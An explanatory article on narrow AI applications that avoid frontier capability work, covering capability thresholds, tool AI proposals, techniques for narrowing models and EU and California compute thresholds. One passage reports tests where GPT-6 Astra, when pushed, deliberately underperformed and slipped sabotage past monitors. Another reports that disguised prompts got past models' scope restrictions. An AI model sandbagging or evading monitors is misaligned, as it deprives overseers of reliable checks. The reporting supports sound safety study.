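# AI applications that avoid frontier capability work: healthcare, routine labour and other narrow uses

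## What it means to build AI without advancing the frontier

AI applications that avoid frontier capability work do useful things, such as reading an X-ray or planning a delivery schedule, without making the most capable general AI models more capable. Much of the AI that hospitals, factories and offices already use is of this kind. The category's boundary is unclear because a product that looks modest to its users can still depend on the most powerful models and help pay for them.

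A medical software firm might train a model on a large archive of mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The model scores how suspicious each new image looks and can do nothing else. Another firm might sell clinics a scheduling product without training any model itself. When a patient writes in to move an appointment, the product sends the message to a commercial language model, gets back a structured request, and changes the calendar. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains general models. In November 2026 it released its latest, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model". All three companies build AI products, but only OpenAI is openly trying to extend what AI can do.

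### Models, training and the frontier

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For the mammogram reader, the example is an image and the right answer is whether the patient turned out to have cancer. For a language model, the example is a piece of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

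Training compute is the total arithmetic that this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers have a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An image-reading model has far fewer parameters and training examples, so its training usually requires a tiny fraction of that.

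Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. It costs much less than the original training, so a hospital or a start-up can afford it.

A general-purpose model is trained without one specific task in mind and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so last year's frontier model is an ordinary one today. A narrow system is an AI system whose model learned one bounded task or domain and cannot competently do much else. An application is a product built around a model for a particular use. The model may be narrow or general, and users often can't tell which.

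Frontier capability work is work whose product makes the most capable general-purpose models more capable, or brings more capable ones sooner. Training Astra counts on any reading. The second condition makes other cases harder to classify. The scheduling firm, for example, trains no models, but it pays a model developer for every message, and the developer can spend that money on its next model.

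### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A developer of a general model has limited control over which abilities the model gains. When OpenAI tested an unfinished Astra model in August 2026, it found large advances in both coding and cybersecurity, as one would expect, since much of hacking is skilled programming. Several developers have responded by setting dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example in biology, hacking or AI research, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards.

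A current example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity abilities, and AI self-improvement (doing AI research that helps build stronger AI). Each can be used for good or harm. For example, the biological knowledge that helps find cures can also make weapons easier to build. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks an ability when its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

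The framework sets two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough for Critical. The first is that the model can, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) of every level of severity in many well-defended real systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the broad goal.

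OpenAI's models climbed this scale quickly in 2026. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that family of models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet tighter security rules, and began to monitor everything the model did when acting on its own. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

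OpenAI released its next pair of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rates Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. Crossing a threshold changed the conditions of release but did not keep these models off the market, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

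The framework would not apply to the mammogram reader, because a program that turns an image into a score cannot develop any of these abilities, however accurate it becomes.

### Why some people want the benefits without the frontier

Those ratings give anyone who doubts the safeguards one reason to ask which benefits of AI require models that need them. OpenAI's own evidence on the safeguards is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but it reported in the same overview that the model had become harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring even better in some tests. Because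 the testers asked for this behaviour, the results do not establish that the model would do it unprompted. They do suggest that monitoring, one of the main ways of checking such models, is becoming less effective as the models become more capable.

Other people worry less about a model escaping control than about what general AI would do to jobs and the distribution of power even if it worked as its makers intend. A third group wants more time. None of these concerns is an objection to using AI to read mammograms, which is why applied work appeals to people who otherwise want AI development to slow down. Some of them make the much stronger claim that society would lose little by doing without general AI.

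### From "tool AI" to the Pro-Human Declaration

The idea is older than current models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the institute, a small organization working on the risks of advanced AI. One objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one, and displays the best, which the user is free to ignore.

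Karnofsky described the agent and the tool as two programs that share a first step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool tells a person the best action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for nearly all existing software and should be the default expectation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level or greater ability in every area.

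He anticipated some objections. One was that a tool might take dangerous steps to collect more data. He answered that it could treat its data as given and openly recommend what else to collect. Another was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He answered that this called for security measures against reckless people and did not support the institute's own research plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, wrote a rebuttal. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, summarises his argument that a tool of that power would pose similar problems of specification and safety. The disagreement is largely about whether the user can judge the output. Anyone can see that a route on a map is sensible, but a 4,000-step plan for curing a disease is much harder to check, and a person who follows it without understanding it provides little protection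 against its errors.

Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default has not held up well, since developers now sell their strongest models largely as agents. He also proposed a tool-AGI, not the narrow AI that people often remember. A tool-AGI would be about as general as a system can be, so building it would be frontier capability work by any definition.

By 2023, commercial language models had made another distinction more pressing, between companies that advance the state of the art in AI and companies that only use it. *AI capabilities vs AI products*, a LessWrong post from that year, called them AI capabilities companies and AI product companies. It gave the example of an app that counts calories from photographs of meals. A few years earlier, an AI company would have had to train a model to do something new, but now it could write instructions in English for a model that someone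 else had trained. The post gave arguments for and against founding a product company if you are worried about AI, and did not conclude that such companies are harmless.

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, imagined a society built on AI tools. Its *AI Pathways* project, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, includes a Tool AI scenario that runs to 2035. In this scenario, according to the institute, developers scale up powerful but controllable systems with limited agency and obtain many of the benefits that people usually expect from AGI. The contributors included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three separate properties of a system, along with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

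The scenario report states that nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. This is weak evidence about expert opinion, since the interviewees were few and the institute chose them. A reader replied that only one of 39 respondents to a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum voted to ban AI agents. A project member answered that interviewees had mostly seen tool AI as a temporary arrangement that would keep the option of AGI open until institutions were better prepared, and that they might have reacted quite differently to a permanent one.

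*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) turned a similar preference into a political platform. It contrasts a "race to replace" people with a path on which "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" extend what people can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition of unions, faith groups, and conservative and progressive organisations drafted the declaration's 33 principles in a series of workshops. The signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, which develops its own general models.

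His signature is less odd given what the declaration covers. It would prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It would also prohibit systems that resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously. It does not ask companies to stop training other general models. In its sponsors' poll of 1,004 likely US voters, 80% favoured human control with strong oversight and 10% favoured fast, lightly regulated AI. Because voters were choosing between those options, the poll is weak evidence of whether they would give up general models for narrow ones.

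### Three separate questions

These proposals set different limits. Karnofsky would have accepted a general model of any strength as long as it only displayed its results. A product company in the 2023 sense could sell a fully autonomous agent as long as someone else had trained the model. Three separate questions help compare actual projects: is the system itself dangerous, does the project speed up the development of frontier models, and does it do good?

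Danger here means severe harm of the kind the thresholds describe, such as help with a weapon or with an attack on a power grid. Testers can measure the relevant abilities directly. A missed tumour is also a harm, but it counts against the system's benefits when researchers ask whether the system does good. Answering that question requires evidence from use, ideally from a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns people or sites by chance to use the system or not, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the system.

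A project advances the frontier if the most capable models would have arrived later, or been weaker, without it. Judging this requires tracing where the project's money, data, staff and findings end up, because testing the product can't settle it. The answer is nearly always a matter of degree.

GPT-6 Cyber is useful, but it also advances the frontier. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 as a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, began to issue fixes soon after hearing of them, which made Firefox users safer. The model also reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and wrote working attacks for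 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model in the same test set-up. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and has so far limited it to approved customers, which restricts access to the model but does not reduce its abilities.

GPT-6 Cyber's effect on the frontier is harder to judge. OpenAI adapted an existing general model, so the work did not necessarily produce a stronger one. But the fees go to OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and its researchers presumably learned things about training agents that they can use again. Although GPT-6 Cyber has only one job, it is not a narrow system, because its skill depends on the underlying general model.

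The scheduling product is in a similar but milder position. It may call a model rated Critical to move a dental appointment, but the patient typing the message can't access the model's hacking ability as long as the firm has restricted what the product passes on.

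## What makes an AI system narrow

GPT-6 Cyber and the mammogram reader are each used for one task, but only the mammogram reader is a narrow system. The difference starts with training, and it affects how much people can learn about a system's errors before using it.

### Training a model for one task

The makers of the mammogram reader first decide that it should output a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of cancer. They then collect images labelled 1 if doctors later confirmed a cancer and 0 if they did not. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system task-specific and notes that developers almost always build one by supervised learning, which means training on examples labelled with the right answers.

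The developers also need a loss function, a formula that turns each mistake into a number. For yes-or-no questions a common choice is

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the right answer)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a woman has cancer and the model gives a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss smaller, so it works directly on the errors that matter in use. The output is also bounded. The score may be too high or too low, but no image can make the model produce anything except a score.

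Before training, the developers set aside some of the data as a test set, which they don't use to train the model. Suppose it covers 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer. The developers choose a score above which the system flags an image. If the system flags 85 of the 100 cancers, its sensitivity is 85%. If it leaves 9,108 of the other 9,900 women unflagged, its specificity is 92%. Because the set contains only 100 cancers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, and a larger test set would narrow that range.

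According to Wang and colleagues, a test of this kind has an obvious target, can cover the inputs the system will receive, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes more advantages, using policing as its example. Developers can calculate the error rate for each ethnic group or age band, and can vary the inputs to see which ones drive a score. A police officer who receives a risk score also knows which part of the decision the machine has made and which part is still the officer's.

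A narrow system can still perform badly. An error rate holds only for cases like those in the test set, so a hospital with different scanners may get worse results. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools in criminal justice, such as facial recognition, have a poor record. But researchers could document that record because they could count the tools' errors.

### Training a general-purpose model

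A language model's main training run is self-supervised, which means nobody has to label the examples, because the right answer, the next token, is already in the text. To predict tokens well across billions of documents, the model has to build an internal representation of language that is also useful for many other tasks, such as translating or summarising.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds helpfully rather than merely continuing the text. A hospital supplier might fine-tune it again on discharge letters. Wang and colleagues argue that a general model remains general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the same internal representation.

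This model's error rate can also be measured, but only for predicting the next token, and a doctor who wants a summary of a patient's notes needs to know how often the summaries are wrong. To measure that, people must first agree on what a correct summary is. A summary can mislead by leaving out one important fact, even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks argue that no settled standard exists for most open-ended writing. They add that even in programming, where a computer can check the results automatically, one study found that code that passed the checks was often unfit for use.

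Developers run tests, but Wang and colleagues explain that these mostly measure broad abilities with exam-style questions, which often bear little resemblance to the work people give the models. Results also change with the wording of the instructions and with later fine-tuning. A human reviewer can catch some errors, but Relins and Birks point out that to check a summary properly, the reviewer has to read the original documents, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save.

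The argument that general models lack an error rate is convincing for free text and weaker elsewhere. A hospital could ask a general model for a yes or no on each of the 10,000 women's mammograms and count the mistakes, just as it would for a narrow system. This would give a real error rate for that version of the model, with those instructions, on that task. It would not measure the model's other abilities, and the hospital would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. The error rate is therefore missing because of open-ended use, which general models are built for and narrow ones do not allow.

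### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

People who call an AI system limited may mean different things. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025) distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre reserves the term AGI for systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building them.

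Here is roughly where four kinds of system fall:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Chatbot using a frontier model | Low | High | High |
| Office agent using the same model | Medium to high | High | High |

An AI system is narrow if it has low generality, however autonomously it acts. AlphaFold only makes predictions and a self-driving car acts on its own in traffic, but both are narrow. A chatbot and an office agent may contain the same model, but the agent has more autonomy because its developers let it send emails, edit files and work for hours without asking anyone.

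In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre describes his categories as points on a continuum, without sharp boundaries. He counts chess programs as narrow but puts MuZero, a DeepMind system, with the general-purpose models because it can adapt to tasks it was not specifically trained for. His "Tool AI" category is much broader than narrow AI, since it can include general models that people keep under reliable control.

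In another chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre suggests that risk rises with the number of properties a system combines. That is a reasonable first guess, but systems with the same number can pose very different risks. The driverless car and the chatbot each have two of the three properties, yet the car can kill a pedestrian, while the chatbot might help someone write malware, which the car could never do. Generality matters most for the dangerous-capability thresholds, although a narrow model can still be hazardous within its own field, as some biology models are.

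### The model and its packaging

A general model can look narrow from outside, as when a hospital chatbot built on one is instructed to discuss only appointments. Relins and Birks argue that the distinction between narrow and general systems "must follow the model, not the wrapper", however specialised the product appears.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models instructed to do a single job would refuse unrelated requests. It used instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including MediScheduler, which was to book, move and cancel medical appointments. Its instructions forbade medical advice and unrelated subjects, and supplied a fixed apology for anything out of scope. The researchers gave the instructions to 20 models that anyone can download and six commercial ones, then asked 3,351 questions from a standard academic exam, all unrelated to the assistants'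 jobs.

Refusal rates varied widely. Meta's small Llama-3.1 model refused only 25% of these plainly off-topic questions, while the largest Qwen-3 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 99%. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 refused 98% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 8%. Some of the strict models also refused legitimate questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused nearly every off-topic question, but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones.

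When the researchers disguised the off-topic questions as ordinary requests, GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 63% and a larger Llama model's fell from 70% to 4%, while Claude Opus 4.1's stayed at 95%. After the larger Llama model had answered one disguised question as a human-resources assistant, it refused only 53% of plainly off-topic questions, down from nearly 100%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well refuse more reliably. But that would not make the chatbot narrow, because unlike the mammogram reader, it would still have the ability to solve an equation it declined to solve.

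Packaging does affect what patients can do with the product. The hospital's supplier could have ordinary software accept only a few fields from the model, such as a date, a doctor's name and the word "cancel", and discard everything else. Patients then couldn't use the product to do algebra. The general model would still be there, however, and a careless software update could expose it again. It therefore makes sense to follow Relins and Birks when assessing the evidence about a system's errors, and to consider the packaging as well when assessing who could misuse it.

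### Making a general model narrower

To make a system narrow in more than its packaging, a developer has to change the model or train a different one. The most direct approach is to train only on data from the chosen domain. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed one way this can fail in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They trained small neural networks to tell whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones in 16 particular positions. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it within two billion examples. When the researchers added four easier tasks, each covering 4 of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task, mostly within 200 million examples.

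Learning the easier tasks helped the model learn the harder ones. If medicine or law works the same way, a model may need broad training to become good at a narrow task. However, Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and note that driverless cars work without being trained on a broad collection of text.

A less drastic option is to filter the training data so that the model remains general but never learns one subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained a classifier to spot medical tokens and stopped the language model from learning to predict them. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model would need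 only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as these models did.

The effects of filtering also seem to last. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters that still resisted learning about biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that subject. But filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training, and researchers do not know which other abilities it can keep out. It also does not produce a narrow system. Rathi and Radford's model lacked medical knowledge and kept everything else, while a narrow medical model would need to keep medical knowledge and lack the rest.

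Distillation trains a new and usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a finished general model, the teacher, on a chosen set of tasks. Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning, which means deleting parts of a model and retraining what is left. For predicting Python code, pruning an existing model took less data than distilling a new one to the same quality.

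Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate "Python part" for a developer to keep. In the small puzzle networks, too, the researchers could often retrain some of an unwanted skill, even after pruning as much as they could without losing the wanted one. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so their results show that pruning makes a model smaller, but not how narrow it becomes.

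Michaud and colleagues connect this to an open question about what general ability is. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, it should be possible in principle to transfer a few of them to a specialised model that performs just as well. If its ability comes from one unified method of thinking, an equally capable narrow model may be hard to build.

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress a particular ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it can make models substantially safer, though it sacrifices some legitimate uses, and that making the change robust has proved difficult. Rathi and Radford write that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, and they found their own filtering ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods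 fail even without an attack, when someone compresses the model by storing each parameter in only 4 bits, as many people do to save memory.

Developers can combine the two techniques. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed an ability in a teacher model, then trained a student model from random parameters to copy the teacher. According to Rathi and Radford, the student can match a model that learned only from harmless data. This is promising, but the student in these experiments needed as many training steps as the original model, which is close to a second full training run.

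Limiting a model's tools costs much less. A company can run an office agent without internet access, or let it draft payments but not send them. This reduces the agent's autonomy and often prevents harm, but it leaves the model as general as before. Of all these methods, only training from scratch on one domain is clearly meant to produce a narrow model. Filtering is the best-supported way to keep a single subject out of a general model.

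### An engineering model outside its domain

Training from scratch on one domain can work even for a language model. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a 37.5-million-parameter model that analyses rotating shafts using Timoshenko beam theory, a standard account of how beams bend and shear. Its training data was 60,000 problems in Portuguese with solutions from conventional engineering software, 621 million tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through this data takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around one forty-millionth of the compute for the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier.

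Mini-Enedina reached a perplexity of about 1.08 on 6,000 held-out problems. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about each next token, and a score of 1 means no uncertainty. The result somewhat overstates the model's ability, because much of each answer is standard program code that is easy to predict. All the answers passed automatic checks on their structure and numbers, but on the hardest problems the model stopped in the right place only 85% of the time.

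When the researchers then asked about historical events, literature and general physics, Mini-Enedina repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. By their own definition, such a model should fail gracefully outside its domain, ideally by recognising that it cannot answer, and they admit that Mini-Enedina did not. They argue that the failure is still useful because any user would notice it at once, unlike a fluent wrong answer from a general model.

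One example is enough to show that a language model can be unable, not just unwilling, to answer questions outside its field. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the researchers describe the test without giving a score. The questions also made the test an easy one. An engineer is unlikely to ask a beam model about literature, but might well ask about a flat plate, which is just outside its domain, and get a tidy but wrong answer. The paper treats detecting such borderline questions as an unsolved problem.

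It is also unclear whether the narrow training made the model better at its job. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not compare the model with a general one fine-tuned on the same problems, and no engineer reviewed its answers. The test problems came from the same software as the training problems, and that software can already solve them.

### Hard cases

Mini-Enedina is narrow in both its data and its abilities, but a model trained on narrow data does not always have narrow abilities. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo 2, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters that learn by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. The researchers wrote puzzles in the four DNA letters. Each showed pairs of short strings linked by a hidden rule, such as reversing the order, and the model had to apply the rule to a new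 string. With one example, Evo 2 did worse than always guessing the most common answer would have. Its accuracy climbed steadily with more examples, much as the accuracy of language models did.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, can work out a rule from examples, although nobody trained it to do so and the skill is not specific to DNA. It is reasonable to call Evo 2 narrow because it cannot hold a conversation or plan a delivery route. But a developer who tested it only on biology would have missed its ability to work out rules, and larger models of the same kind might have other such abilities.

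Comet is a hard case for a different reason. It learns as a general model does and has broad ability within medicine, yet it can't write an essay. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes how it learned from 115 billion events in patients' records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. It predicts one event after another to produce a possible future for the patient, and clinicians can use these futures to answer many kinds of question without training a new model for each. Because its output is a series of coded events, a hospital can measure its error rate for each question by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients, even though nobody listed the questions in advance.

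Combining systems creates the other difficulty. A hospital might link a speech transcriber, a mammogram reader and a bed planner until the combined system covers most of its routine work. Aguirre favours such composites, arguing that they could be highly general and capable while people still monitored and controlled them, because no single part would come close to AGI. If every part really was narrow, the composite would also have only the abilities people had deliberately built in, unlike a general model.

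However, the error rates of the parts are not enough to determine the error rate of the whole. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, all five are right only 77% of the time. One part may also produce output unlike anything in the next part's training data, so the hospital would have to test the whole chain as well as each part.

Something must also decide which part handles each request. Leitão Filho and colleagues propose a general model that passes requests to narrow specialists. Under Relins and Birks's rule, a general model at any step makes the whole chain count as general-purpose in a safety assessment. The hospital could avoid this by having staff choose from a fixed menu, if they were willing to.

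## Where the law separates narrow models from general ones

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for AI products and another for the models inside them. The rules for models apply only to general-purpose ones, so developers need to know whether their model counts as one. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition applies however the developer sells the model, which fits Relins and Birks's view that the model matters rather than the product built around it.

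### The Commission's test

"Significant generality" is hard for a developer to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler, indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission considered listing the tasks a general model must be able to do, but found this unworkable. It singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

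An earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the small models it had used as references were academic research projects rather than the commercial models the Act is meant to cover.

A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it fails. The European Commission's hypothetical examples of the first exception include a model that transcribes speech and another that sharpens low-resolution images, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. Both pass the test because they generate text or images, but the Commission excludes them because each does only that one task. A model that plays chess or forecasts the weather fails the test because it produces neither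 language nor pictures from text.

By the same reasoning, the mammogram reader stays outside the definition however much compute its makers use, because it produces only a score. A program that writes radiology reports would be harder to classify. If its training exceeded 10²³ FLOP, its developer, like the transcriber's, would have to argue that it can't competently write anything else.

### Which models cross the line

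The guidelines use the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with one billion parameters to reach the limit, it needs

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

or about 17 trillion tokens of training text. The European Commission worked through eight real models without naming them. One had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the limit. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over it. The smaller model therefore counts as general-purpose and the larger one does not, unless one of the exceptions applies.

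For models that do not learn from text, it is often easier to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved

RETFound, a model from Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, looks for signs of disease in images of the retina. It took about two weeks to train on eight A100 chips. In its example for this type of chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, training RETFound took 8 × 1.2 million seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI puts AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version of the protein model, at about 3 × 10²¹. Outsiders usually have to estimate the training compute of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, and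 newer frontier models may well have used more.

| Model | What it produces | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Enedina | Engineering solutions in text | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1/700,000 |
| RETFound | Predictions from retinal images | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1/70 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Shapes of proteins | 3 × 10²¹ | 1/30 |
| Evo 2 (largest version) | DNA sequences | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20 times |
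| Grok 4 | Text on any subject | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 times |

These figures are rough, and several could be wrong by a factor of two, but that hardly matters when Grok 4 used more than 100,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Evo 2 is harder to classify. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which puts it well over the compute limit, but it does not meet the other criterion because it does not generate language or pictures. A regulator could still call it general-purpose if it competently did a wide range of distinct tasks, though its ability to work out rules from examples probably falls well short of that.

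The 10²³ limit also covers many models below the frontier. Around the time the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the limit and another 126 that might be. The duties at this level are mostly documentation. Developers must describe the model to regulators and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, developers whose models were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

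### Systemic risk and the higher thresholds

The Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A model with about 100 billion parameters would pass this threshold if trained on 17 trillion tokens. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

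The developer also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, so notification can come before the model exists. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

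The most advanced models keep improving, but the threshold has not changed. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. A review was, however, among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

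The main legal change of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the AI Act but left its articles on systemic risk unchanged (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Enforcement against model developers began six days later. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

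California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the developer trained them on broad data and designed them for general output, so a weather model of any size is exempt. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, uses the same threshold. Grok 4 would exceed all of these thresholds, while a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed only the lowest.

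### A hospital that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a hospital downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model is presumed to be general-purpose but not to pose systemic risk. The hospital fine-tunes it on a million discharge letters of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁹, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

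Whether the hospital now has a model developer's duties depends on the one-third rule. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, around 1,700 times what the hospital used. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the hospital would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

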